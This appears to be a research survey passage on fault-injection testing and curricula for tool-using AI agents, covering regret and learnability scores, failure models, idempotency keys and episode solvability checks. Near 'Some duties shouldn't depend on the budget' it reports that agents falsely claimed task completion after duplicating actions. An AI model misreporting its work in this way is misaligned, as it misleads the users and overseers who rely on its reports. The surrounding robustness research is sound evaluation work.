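Following earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues, they instead use p(1 − p) directly and call it *learnability*. Here p is the chance that the agent has a successful run to learn from, and 1 − p is how much it could still improve. The product is also the variance of a pass/fail result. It peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and is zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

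Their training method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), typically tries the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains on an equal mix of those and new random levels, and refreshes the selection every 50 updates. To compare methods, the researchers ran each trained agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then reran it on the levels where it did worst so that bad luck in the first runs wouldn't affect its score. In single-agent JaxNav, all the methods performed similarly on average across the whole set, but SFL did better on the worst levels. It also beat PLR and ACCEL on the worst levels in standard mazes, though most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes.

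In the same paper, a method called Perfect Regret scored levels by the agent's failure rate, 1 − p, but sampled only levels known to be solvable. In single-agent JaxNav, it was the only method that matched SFL on both the worst random levels and the hand-designed ones. The same score did poorly without the restriction to solvable levels, because it ranked unsolvable levels first. So once a tester has confirmed that an episode can be won, the agent's failure rate is a good estimate of its regret.

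### Six episodes, four scores

The next table applies the scores to the payment task, assuming accurate predictions and many attempts for maximum Monte Carlo. The best-of-four column uses an antagonist exactly as good as the agent under test. The success rates are again made up.

| Episode | Success rate | True regret | Best of four minus mean | Maximum Monte Carlo | Learnability (or positive value loss) |
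|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A down throughout | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| G times out until call 6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| A and B down throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A down, B times out until call 9, agent gives up | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two contradictory invoices, agent guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| G refuses all payments in a random 70% of runs | 0.3 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

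Learnability ranks the timeouts at G above the loss of A, which is the reverse of the order regret gives. This order suits training because an agent that wins 70 percent of its runs produces more useful examples than one that wins 20 percent. But a tester usually wants the more serious weakness, the loss of A, ranked first.

The early surrender in the fourth row is the most serious weakness in the table, yet every estimate of its regret is zero. Judged only by the agent's own attempts, it is indistinguishable from the loss of both A and B. Only outside evidence, such as results from a more patient reference agent, can show whether the episode can be won.

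The last two rows show that learnability doesn't filter out chance. The contradictory invoices get the highest possible learnability even though the agent has nothing to learn from them. Rutherford and colleagues limit SFL to deterministic environments with pass/fail results, where a mix of passes and failures usually means the agent could do better.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) extends learnability beyond pass/fail tasks by using the variance of the returns. Its method combines this score with a new way of choosing levels, and it beat earlier methods in two of three environments. Partial credit distorts this score, as it does regret. If G is permanently down and the agent earns 0.4 for fetching the invoice in a quarter of its runs and nothing in the rest, the variance is 0.4² × 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.03. The episode gets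 a small positive score although nobody can complete the task.

Learnability can also miss rare skills. Mead and colleagues tested agents in mazes where a locked door may block the way to the goal, so the agent must find a key first. Few random mazes require the key, and SFL did poorly on test mazes that required it. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final result alone may give too little information about such levels, and propose a score called *Maximised Negative Advantage*, which uses the whole run. In its simplest form, it subtracts the return predicted at the start from the highest predicted total at any later point. Suppose an agent's predicted return rises from 0.2 to 0.9 when it fetches the correct invoice, and it then pays the wrong amount. The score is 0.7, because the agent reached a position from which it should have succeeded. Positive value loss would be zero, since the run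 ended in failure.

An overoptimistic V could give unwinnable levels a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved. With this score, PLR went from extremely poor results on the key mazes to the best among the existing methods they compared. But the rule also gives zero to the early surrender in the fourth row. The derivation also assumes a deterministic environment. If chance plays a part, a prediction may rise through luck, and the later loss may not be the agent's fault.

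### Regret that no training can remove

In the contradictory-invoice episode, even an exact measure of regret is misleading. The regret is *irreducible* because no policy can remove it using only what the agent can observe.

Chance can produce the same apparent regret as missing information. Monette and colleagues give the example of an agent whose expected return cannot rise above 0.7, which leaves a regret of 0.3. If the agent is limited by missing information, the regret is real, because someone with that information would earn 1. If the limit comes from pure chance, nobody can expect more than 0.7 and the true regret is zero, but an estimate that compares the agent with its luckiest run would still give 0.3.

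In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman and colleagues tested how much irreducible regret harms training. They gave a version of PLR the exact regret as its score, which ruled out estimation errors as the cause. In the experiment with the T-shaped mazes described earlier, PLR trained its agent almost entirely on those mazes, and the agent solved few ordinary ones. In another experiment, the adversary could blank out everything the agent saw. PLR then trained the agent mostly on runs where it saw nothing, although the agent still solved many test mazes.

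A game with 64 levers shows the effect most clearly. One lever is correct and earns 1, and the others earn −1. The adversary can hide which lever is correct, which makes all rewards ten times larger. With the answer hidden, a random guess earns about −9.7 on average and the best possible return is 10, so the regret is about 19.7. With the answer visible, the regret can't exceed 2. PLR therefore trained almost exclusively on hidden answers, and its agent failed even when the correct lever was visible.

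ReMiDi's later stages exclude levels that the agent can't tell apart from earlier ones. It scored perfectly when the answers were visible, but when they were hidden it did no better than PLR, and both found the right lever about one time in 64. Both agents satisfied the minimax regret criterion, which doesn't constrain how well an agent does on levels where its regret is below the maximum.

The researchers also trained simulated robots to walk. Some levels disturbed the robot's movements, while others required a particular action that the robot had no way of knowing. The table gives average returns over ten random seeds for tests without disturbances.

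| Robot | PLR with exact regret | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

These differences are large partly because Beukman and colleagues designed the experiments to contain a lot of irreducible regret. They acknowledge that it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, and that it affects methods less when they use imperfect estimates of regret. It may affect a fault search more if the search can inject false tool results, because such faults easily produce situations that look the same but require different actions. Using ReMiDi also requires computing which sequences of observations are possible in which levels. That is easy in a small maze, but much harder for an agent that reads free text from its tools.

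### Lost training signal in language models

Developers often train language-model agents with *group-relative* methods, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from the group. With eight attempts and a success rate of 2 percent, all eight fail in about 85 percent of groups. At a success rate of 50 percent, fewer than 1 percent of groups have eight identical results.

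*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives how the training signal depends on difficulty in a simplified setting with one task, a pass/fail reward r and a success rate p. Each update is proportional to r − p, the difference between the actual and expected reward. The average of (r − p)² is the variance, p(1 − p), so the expected squared size of the update is proportional to learnability. This assumes that the other factor in the update has a similar size after a success and after a failure. Learnability is zero when the agent always fails, so an adversary that makes tasks impossible wastes nearly all the computing power used on them. But high learnability doesn't show that the signal teaches anything useful. For example, an agent that guesses between two invoices gets the strongest possible signal because it succeeds about half the time.

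GenEnv trains two language models together. One writes batches of tasks, each with a description, the available tools and a way to check the answer. The other attempts them. If the agent solves a share p̂ of a batch, the task writer's reward is

exp(−β(p̂ − α)²),

where α is the target success rate, set to 0.5, and β determines how quickly the reward falls away from the target. The task writer then trains on its own tasks, with more weight on those that earned a higher reward. Batches with a success rate outside 0.4 to 0.6 don't count towards its training.

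A batch of impossible tasks has a success rate of zero, so GenEnv drops it. But the success rate, p̂, is an average over different variations of a task, so a batch with half trivial and half impossible variations has a rate of 0.5 and earns the full reward, although no task in it has the right difficulty. GenEnv also keeps only well-formed attempts for later training, such as those whose tool calls run without errors, but this doesn't check whether the task can be solved.

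Guo and colleagues started both models from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The agent's scores improved on all five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | With GenEnv |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | 14.2 | 54.5 |
| BFCL (function calls) | 7.0 | 41.8 |
| API-Bank (tool use) | 61.6 | 79.1 |
| Bamboogle (questions that need several steps) | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| TravelPlanner (travel plans) | 14.3 | 16.6 |

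The two largest gains are on tests that the researchers broke into single steps or turns, so these gains don't show that the agent completes whole tasks that much more often. During training, the agent's success rate on generated tasks rose from 14 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, as intended. The researchers also ran a version whose task writer produced new tasks but never learned from the reward, to isolate the effect of matching difficulty. The full method did 12.3 percent better than this version. An agent trained with the full method also scored slightly higher on a validation set (0.458 against 0.438) than one trained on 3.3 times as much synthetic data from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model.

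Other recent curricula, like SPADE, also rely on success rates. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites other adaptive training environments for language models, including RLVE and SCALER.

A target success rate of 50 percent suits training better than testing. A tester who used GenEnv's reward and filter would discard the case where A is lost, which the agent survives only 20 percent of the time, and give the full reward to the case with two contradictory invoices.

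## Writing a failure model for a tool-using agent

Regret and learnability can rank faults, but someone still has to decide which faults the search may use. Molly defines these with only three numbers. A tool-using agent needs a longer failure model because its tools aren't all interchangeable, some of their actions can't be undone, and a false reply from a tool can look exactly like a true one.

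### What the agent sees when a tool fails

The table sorts common faults by what an agent can do about them.

| Fault | What the agent observes | How it can recover | What the model must limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool outage | An error on every call | Switch to a substitute | Which tools can go down, and how many in each group of substitutes |
| Timeout, request not carried out | No reply | Try again | The last call on which it can happen |
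| Lost acknowledgement | No reply, although the tool has acted or still will | Check what happened, or repeat the request in a form that can't take effect twice | How late the request can take effect, and which tools this can happen to |
| Stale data | A normal reply without the latest changes | Wait and read again, or ask another source | The longest lag |
| False result | A normal reply with the wrong content | Compare it with independent evidence | How many sources can be false, and which evidence stays true |

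The agent sees only what the second column describes, and different faults can look the same. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built this ambiguity into a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Four of its twelve fault modes give the agent the same timeout. In one, the service never carries out the request, so the agent should resend it. In another, the service carries out the request but the reply is lost, so the agent should not resend it. In the other two, the request is still on its way and takes effect after 90 seconds in one mode and after 40 seconds to two hours in the other.

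Stale data makes it harder to find out which of these has happened. In Li's sandbox, the search function for sent email lags by two minutes, so an agent that checks straight after a timeout finds nothing even if the email went out. When an acknowledgement was lost and the agent checked before retrying, it repeated the action in 13.4 percent of episodes with lagging records and 0.8 percent of episodes with current records. A failure model that allows stale data should set a maximum lag, and the tool's description should state it, because the agent may have no other way to know how long to wait.

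False results give the agent even less sign that something went wrong. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* uses the example of a truncated result, which leaves the agent with no error message to reason about.

### Paying once after a lost acknowledgement

If a call times out at G, retrying it may pay the invoice twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also describes this danger. Looking up past payments before retrying helps only if the first request has already arrived or will never arrive.

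Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Suppose the first payment request never arrives in one world and arrives very late in another. Until the late request arrives, the agent sees the same thing in both worlds, a timeout followed by an empty payment record. To finish the task in the first world, the agent must eventually pay again. It will do the same in the second world, and if the original request arrives after that, the invoice is paid twice.

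When an action had completed but the reply was lost, the six strongest models Li tested repeated the action in only 0.5 percent of episodes, because they usually checked first. They repeated it in 56 percent of episodes when the request was still in flight.

One remedy is a known limit on how late a request can take effect. When every delay was fixed at 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99 percent of episodes exactly right. When delays ran up to two hours, software that waited an hour still got only 84 percent right.

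The other remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the agent attaches to a request. The service acts on each label at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the agent can safely retry. In Li's original sandbox, only billing and one social network accepted keys. When every action that needed a key accepted one, agents used keys in 98 percent of the episodes with faults, and the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 percent. None of the 432 late requests that agents retried with the original key led to a duplicate.

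Keys also protect against a fault that the agent can't notice. In one of Li's fault modes, the network delivers a request twice and the agent receives an ordinary success message. The six strongest models produced duplicates in 74 percent of these episodes. Only a key sent with the first request can prevent the second execution, so a fair failure model shouldn't allow this fault in a tool that doesn't accept keys.

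*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives a rule for judging a single retry. A retry is justified if the original idempotency key protects it, or if the agent's observations rule out that the first request has taken effect or still could. The key protects the retry only if the service still has a record of it and the repeated request has the same content. The benchmark tests each decision in every hidden situation that fits the agent's observations, so it catches a reckless retry even if that retry happened to work.

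The results show that a valid key makes a task solvable but not trivial. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reused the valid key in all 40 decisions when the prompt mentioned no other key. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid one in only 10 of 40. Two related models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The study covers only four software tasks, but picking the wrong key is an avoidable mistake, which is what a fault search should look for.

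If G offers a payment lookup but no keys, the model has to limit how late a payment can take effect. Suppose A is down and G times out through call 6. The agent can get the invoice from B on call 2 and send the payment on call 3. If that payment can take effect up to seven calls later, on call 10, the agent can look it up on call 11 and, if G hasn't paid, pay on call 12. With a delay of eight calls, the lookup would have to wait until call 12, leaving no call for the payment. A policy given G's recovery time could avoid the problem by waiting until call 7 to make its first payment, but an ordinary agent doesn't have that information.

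### Evidence that can expose a false result

The model also has to guarantee evidence against each false result, because limiting their number doesn't make them fair, as the two contradictory invoices show. SSCBench, a benchmark by He and colleagues, requires such evidence to be within the agent's reach. They specify that it must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false reply, concern the same item in the same state, and be unaltered by the injected fault. Together with what the agent already knows, it must be enough to contradict the false statement. In the payment task, archive B would fail this test if it copied its records from A, because a false amount stored in A would then appear in both.

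He and colleagues injected four kinds of false statement into retail and airline tasks. They tested five agents on 120 cases, in 1,191 runs total. Each agent faced a fault only in tasks it had already solved without one, so any failure was more likely to be due to the fault. The table shows how often agents relied on the false statement. It counts one run per agent per case and excludes unclear results and control cases.

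| False statement | Where the contradicting evidence was | Runs that relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| A return flight has an earlier date | In the same reply | 149 of 149 |
| A payment belongs to a different category | In the same reply | 89 of 150 |
| An ordered item has a different option | In the product record | 47 of 58 |
| A reservation change has succeeded | In the unchanged reservation | 101 of 141 |

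The agents accepted the false return date every time, although the outbound flight in the same reply contradicted it. They had the information they needed to notice the error, so the agents were at fault.

Agents differed widely when they had to look for the evidence themselves. After the failed reservation change, GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before using the false information in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it in 30 runs. Interface wording also mattered. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation back, and the number of runs that relied on the false success rose from 76 of 115 to all 115. Agents could still find the evidence, so the task remained winnable, but they were less likely to look. A tester comparing agents should therefore keep such wording the same for all of them.

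*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that return false information, without guaranteeing that agents had a way to detect it. The agents used ten retrieved passages to judge whether claims were true and had no independent way to check. With no false passages added, 7.9 percent of their verdicts were wrong. The error rate rose to 40.2 percent with one false passage, 55.8 percent with three and 57.9 percent with five. All five models tested date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

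If one passage in ten is false, the accurate ones may still be enough to settle the question, but if five are false, the agent can't simply follow the majority. However, Zhan and colleagues leave out runs in which the agent declined to give a verdict, so an agent can avoid every error by abstaining. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of caution, which is a safety property. If the task required a correct verdict, the tester would have to guarantee enough accurate evidence to reach one.

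A tool that returns false results can also waste the agent's calls. In another experiment, Zhan and colleagues planted fake papers in a citation network, with links that could lead an agent in a circle. Each agent had ten tool calls. GPT-4o entered a trap in 94.6 percent of its runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3 percent, and trapped agents typically wasted about half their calls. An agent can fail this way without believing anything false, so a failure model that allows false results should also limit how many calls they can use up.

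### A failure model for the payment task

For the payment task, a tester could write the following model:

- At most one of A and B can go down permanently, on any call. G can't go down permanently.
- G can time out on any call up to and including call 6, whether or not it has carried out the payment. From call 7, it answers normally, and no earlier request takes effect after that unless it carries a key.
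- G accepts a key with every payment and pays at most once per key during the run.
- A and B return current and correct data whenever they answer, because two sources alone can't settle a disagreement.
- The run lasts 12 calls, and the agent has enough tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, for all of them.

Suppose an agent queries A first, switches to B after one error, and then keeps sending the payment with the same key until G confirms it. It has the invoice by call 2, whichever source the adversary removes. G can time out on calls 3 to 6 but has to answer on call 7, so in the worst case the agent succeeds on call 7. No policy can guarantee an earlier payment, because G may do nothing until then.

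The recovery slack is six calls. The payment needs one of them, which leaves five for mistakes. An agent that keeps calling A can get ten errors and still finish by fetching the invoice from B on call 11 and paying on call 12.

The model should also specify how the injector counts calls. Here, G recovers after the sixth call of the run, regardless of which tools the agent has called. The injector in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* instead waits for the first call to the chosen tool, then follows a stated rule for how long the fault lasts. If the payment task worked that way and the first four calls to G timed out, the quick agent would still pay on call 7. An agent that first made five calls to A would get the invoice on call 6, meet the timeouts on calls 7 to 10 and pay on call 11. Under the original rule, it would also pay on call 7.

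An agent can run out of tokens before it reaches its call limit. If each call uses 800 tokens, including the agent's reasoning and the reply, an agent with a 5,000-token limit can make only six calls. It would run out just before G recovers, and the test would measure the token limit rather than the agent's ability to recover. The token limit has to be at least 5,600 for the quickest agent to succeed and 9,600 to allow all 12 calls.

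Finally, the fault injector has to follow the failure model exactly. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tests agents with unreliable tools, requires its injector to choose failures based on the task, the tool, the position of the call and a fixed seed, so that the same faults occur in a comparison run. It also forbids the injector from presenting a hard failure as a success. Without that rule, an error in the injector could turn an outage the failure model allows into a false result it excludes.

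### Why a fault rate is not a budget

Many benchmarks make each call fail with a fixed probability. This sets the average number of faults but doesn't limit the number in any one run, and its effect depends heavily on task length.

Suppose a task requires 50 operations, each call fails independently with probability 0.3, and the agent gets three tries at each operation. An operation fails only if all three tries fail, which happens with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. The chance that all 50 operations succeed is therefore (1 − 0.027)⁵⁰, or about 25 percent, so even an agent that makes no mistakes fails about three episodes in four. If the failure probability per call is 0.1 instead, the agent succeeds about 95 percent of the time. If it stays at 0.3 but the task has only five operations, the agent succeeds about 87 percent of the time.

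A fault rate protects an adversarial search from unsolvable runs even less than it protects a random test. If every call in the payment task fails with probability 0.3, an agent has fewer than the two working calls it needs in only about one run in 65,000. A random test will probably never produce such a run, but an adversary that can choose the random seed will look for one, and the fault rate doesn't prevent this.

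A per-call fault rate also exposes careful agents to more faults, because every extra check is another call that can fail. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* avoids this by placing a fault only at one chosen step.

*ReliabilityBench* has three fault levels, labelled 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but its configuration sets the actual rates at 0.075, 0.175 and 0.275 per call. The heaviest level includes account suspensions, which the benchmark classes as unrecoverable. The settings contain only rates and weights, so they don't prevent a suspension from affecting a tool that the task requires.

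The published experiments used only the middle level and a version without faults. They covered 20 short tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two models from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. A simple agent design recovered from 38 of 47 explicit errors, while a design that reflects on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. When the benchmark injected one type of fault at a time, agents passed 98.75 percent of runs with timeouts and 93.75 percent with rate limits, which make a service refuse requests that arrive too quickly. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is only four runs, although the paper concludes that rate limits do the most damage.

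Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used a fixed fault probability of 0.2. They tested 15 models on customer-service tasks and on general research tasks that involve browsing and handling files. Their score is accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1, and most models scored close to 1. Retrying could explain much of this. If faults are independent and temporary, an agent that tries each operation up to three times would complete a five-operation task in 96 percent of episodes. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they introduced cover only some of what agents face in practice.

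### One fault per group of substitutes

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to a budget. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, contains 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. For each task, the researchers first graph the tool calls it needs, including any substitutes, and then list all the valid paths through the graph. In most tasks, at least one tool or sequence of tools has a substitute.

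ToolMaze allows one fault in each group of substitute tools and assigns it to whichever tool the agent uses first. In the payment task, it would break A or B, depending on which the agent tried first. Every agent that uses the group therefore encounters the fault but still has another route. If the fault were fixed to A in advance, any agent that started with B would avoid it.

The benchmark allows 25 steps. Its longest listed path has 15 calls, so an agent that makes one call per step has at least ten steps left for recovery.

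Zhu and colleagues ran each task without faults and with four kinds of fault. Each fault was an explicit error or a false result, and it affected one call or every call to the tool. They tested nine models, each with an ordinary prompt and again with one that warned of tool failures and explained how to recover. Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 percent of the tasks with the ordinary prompt, the highest share of any model. The table shows its results with faults.

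| Fault | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| One error | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Errors on every call | 27.0% | 39.5% |
| One false result | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| False results on every call | 6.0% | 25.3% |

The warning almost eliminated the damage from a single error, so the model could recover but often didn't without being prompted. False results remained a serious problem. The low scores are hard to interpret, though, because ToolMaze's rule guarantees a working substitute but not evidence that the first tool's answer is false. Some false results, such as a negative stock count, are obviously wrong. But an agent might not notice a plausible but wrong price, and would then have no reason to try the substitute. Adding SSCBench's evidence requirement would fix this.

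A quarter of ToolMaze's tasks have a single path with no substitutes. ToolMaze injects permanent faults into these tasks too, then counts an agent as successful if it stops gracefully. Graceful stopping is reasonable to test, but it is a different task, and a combined score does not show how often agents completed the original one.

### Real outages respect no budget

One objection is that real failures don't follow rules like these. A single network problem can take down A, B and G together and last all day. An agent that passes every admissible test will still fail then, and its users may not care that the fault set was inadmissible. Rabanser and colleagues argue for benchmarks whose fault probabilities mirror real-world changes.

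A budget defines what the agent is responsible for and doesn't predict what will happen. If G is down for the whole run, no agent can pay the invoice, so replacing or retraining the agent won't help. The people who run the system would have to add a second gateway or extend the deadline.

This reply is convincing for a search meant to find an agent's weaknesses, but it doesn't help a company that wants to know how many invoices will go unpaid next month. It needs realistic failure rates, including the rates of outages that no agent could survive, and a random test based on them will give a better estimate than an adversarial search. A tester will often need both kinds of test because they measure different things.

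A budget of one outage among A and B makes sense only if they can fail separately. If both run on the same server, a single crash removes both, so the tester should treat them as one tool for which the agent has no substitute.

A tester who sets the budget after seeing the results can also use it to excuse failures, because a slightly smaller limit can make almost any failure inadmissible. The tester should set the budget before the search, based on the available substitutes and what the tools' providers promise.

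Some duties shouldn't depend on the budget. An agent can't be expected to pay while G is down, but it can avoid claiming that it has paid. Li's agents often failed at this kind of honesty, reporting the task as completed in 90 percent of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action.

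## Checking that an episode can be won while searching for faults

Suppose the tester who wrote the failure model for the payment task overlooked that archive B requires a login that only A issues. The model lets A go down permanently because B should be able to replace it. But if A is down from the first call, no agent can log in to B and pay the invoice, so the episode is unwinnable even though the fault set is admissible. An adversary looking for failures will soon find this fault set, because the agent fails under it every time.

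Checking a fault set against the rules doesn't catch such errors, so the tester also has to check whether the episode can be won. The tester can use a replay, a script, a planner or a stronger model. These methods differ in the resources they need and in whether a success shows that the episode can be won without knowing the faults in advance.

### Replays and scripts

The easiest check is to replay a sequence of calls that should work. If A is down, for example, the sequence could fetch the invoice from B and pay through G. If the replay succeeds with the faults switched on, the episode is solvable with foresight, because someone who knew the faults could have chosen that sequence. It doesn't show that an agent could have chosen it from the tools' replies alone. With the two contradictory invoices, the tester knows which one is false and can replay a payment of the other's amount. That replay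 succeeds whether A's or B's invoice is false, but no agent can tell which amount to pay.

The faults have to be on during the replay, because a run without them can't show that the evidence contradicts the injected statement. He and colleagues require a recorded run in the faulted environment as evidence that an agent could have exposed a false result in time. If they find no such run, they class the candidate as unresolved rather than impossible. Each recording belongs to one exact conversation, and they reuse it in another only if the identifiers, permissions and evidence it depends on still hold. For false product options, they went through 84 candidates to fill 30 places, and after a final review they replaced 16 of the cases they had first chosen.

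A failed replay proves just as little in the payment task, since the recording may contain an expired login or an old invoice number. A replay also can't react to what happens. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) uses this limitation by freezing a model's proposed actions before injecting faults, so the results reflect the software that carries out the actions rather than the model's reasoning.

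The tester could write the quick agent from the last section as a script that reacts to replies, switching archives after an error and reusing its payment key. The script has no access to the fault list, so it works only from the replies an agent would get. If it wins this episode and every other admissible, winnable episode that looks the same up to the payment, the episode is solvable without foresight.

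For a small task, the tester can run one script against every set of faults the failure model allows. In the failure model from the last section, A or B can go down on any of 12 calls, or neither goes down, which gives 25 cases. On each of the first six calls, G can answer normally, time out without paying, or time out after paying. That makes 25 × 3⁶, or 18,225 fault sets, ignoring the exact moment at which a late payment takes effect, which the key makes harmless. The script doesn't use a language model, so a simulator can probably run all 18,225 in minutes. If the script wins every time, every episode the failure model allows is fair, and the tester doesn't need to check them one by one. With the forgotten login, the script would fail whenever A was down from the first call, and the tester would notice the mistake before testing any agent.

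### Planning over tool dependencies

The tester gives a planner a list of what each tool needs and provides. The planner removes the tools that the faults disable and searches for a chain of calls that still reaches the goal. Because the planner has the list of faults, finding a plan shows only that the episode is solvable with advance knowledge of them. To show that it is solvable without that knowledge, the planner would have to produce a plan that branches on the tools' replies, such as "call A, and if it returns an error, call B".

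A planner can also prove that an episode is unwinnable, which replays and scripts can't do. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) uses this kind of check on randomly generated tasks and levels. The check breaks each task into the possible paths to its goal and counts the task as solvable if the agent can reach the objects needed for at least one path. It also tracks the order in which the agent could open locked doors, because some orders may leave the agent stuck. When tasks and levels were drawn independently, 3 to 4 percent of the pairs were solvable. Choosing tasks to suit the level raised the share to about 85 percent.

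The planner can give a wrong answer because it checks only the listed dependencies. If the list omits B's login, the planner will accept the loss of A. It will also accept the two contradictory invoices, because the list shows only which tools connect, not whether their replies are true.

A planner can also make the opposite mistake and judge a solvable task impossible. ToolMaze's 100 most complex tasks have 600 listed paths in total, but Zhu and colleagues remove redundant and needlessly long paths from the list. A fault set that cuts every listed path might therefore leave one of the removed paths working.

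### Repeated attempts by a stronger model

A tester without a script or a reliable list of dependencies can let a stronger model try the episode. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Endless Terminals* for automatically generated command-line tasks. They had OpenAI's o3 attempt each task 16 times and kept the tasks it solved at least once. This removed about half of the candidates and left 3,255 tasks. o3 solved roughly half of those in all 16 attempts.

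This rule can reject episodes that are winnable. If the solver's attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A solver that succeeds 10 percent of the time fails all of 8 attempts with probability 0.43, all of 16 with probability 0.19, and all of 32 with probability 0.03. At a success rate of 2 percent, it fails all 32 attempts more than half the time. Extra attempts don't help if the solver always fails for the same reason, such as giving up after five errors.

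The rule can also accept unfair episodes. A solver that guesses between the two contradictory invoices has an over 99 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁸) of winning at least one of 8 attempts. A single win shows only that some winning sequence exists. To show that the episode is solvable without foresight, the tester needs a solver that wins nearly every time, and confirming this takes many runs. A solver with a true success rate of 83 percent wins 16 out of 16 attempts about one time in 20. To rule out rates below 95 percent with the same confidence, the tester needs 59 wins in a row.

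*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) distinguishes environments rejected as broken from those rejected as too hard. It first uses written criteria and a language-model judge to remove broken environments from a pool of 14,399. It then labels the remaining environments "too hard" if a capable reference agent can't solve them. A fault search needs the same distinction, because an agent's failure to solve an episode doesn't prove that the episode is impossible.

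### A language model and a script under the same faults

Running a reference solver alongside the agent can also show which failures to blame on the agent. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) had a language model and a script each control a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a red block and put it in a marked zone. The language model was Llama 3, an open model from 2024, and the script computed its movements directly from the block's true position. Both attempted 75 episodes with the same random seeds and fault settings.

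| Fault | Episodes each | Script succeeded | Language model succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delayed sensor data | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Movement targets shifted out of reach | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed data and slipping grip | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted plan | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| All episodes | 75 | 48 (64%) | 33 (44%) |

The whole difference between the language model and the script comes from the corrupted plans. In the other 60 episodes, both succeeded 33 times and failed in the same 27, even though the script had perfect information about the block's position. Without the script for comparison, one might have blamed the language model for all 42 of its failures.

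However, the script is a poor reference for the corrupted-plan fault, which damages the text of the language model's plan. The script never writes its plan as text, so its 15 successes don't show that the language model could have won. The system also rejects a damaged plan and ends the episode without asking for a new one, so the model had no chance to recover. Joy therefore treats this fault as a test of the interface, not of the model's reasoning.

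The 27 shared failures don't prove that those episodes were unwinnable, either. Twelve of them involved a slipping grip, and neither planner picks the block up again after dropping it. Joy acknowledges that recovering from a drop would take a routine for grasping the block again. With one, a planner might have won some of these episodes, although the limit of 5.25 simulated seconds per episode may be too short. A tester who threw out all 27 would risk losing fair episodes. A reference solver needs the skills to recover from the fault, and it has to do so through the same interface as the agent.

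### Checking altered tasks by reading them

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) relied on a language model's judgement instead of a solver. They took 25 tasks each from the benchmarks APEX-Agents, which covers professional work such as investment banking and law, and Toolathlon, which covers tasks across several software applications. They altered one of four parts of each task (the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions) in one of three ways, by removing needed information, adding irrelevant information or introducing an error. With these 12 kinds of change, they tested ten models on 300 altered episodes per benchmark.

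A language model that had not written the changes compared every altered task with the original. It checked that only the intended part had changed, that the goal and the expected answer were the same, that at least one way to succeed remained, and that the task still ran. Where a benchmark had its own validators, Xu and colleagues used those too. They replaced any altered task that failed a check with a newly generated one.

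In one task, the agent had to work out how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The change removed the buyer's valuation multiple, 17.1, from the notes of an earlier conversation. The episode could still be won because the number appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open, and a simulated user would supply it on request. The agent answered $2,097.0 million instead of $5,871.6 million. The failure was the agent's fault because it neither checked the deck for the number nor asked the user.

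Other cases are harder to judge by reading. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues don't report how many candidates the verifier rejected or how often it was wrong, and no solver confirmed that the accepted tasks could be completed. Some of the drop may come from tasks that the changes made impossible. The ten models' existing results could serve as a partial check. If any model fully completed an altered task, that task is solvable at least with foresight, and someone could inspect the rest by hand.

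### Cutting the routes the agent uses

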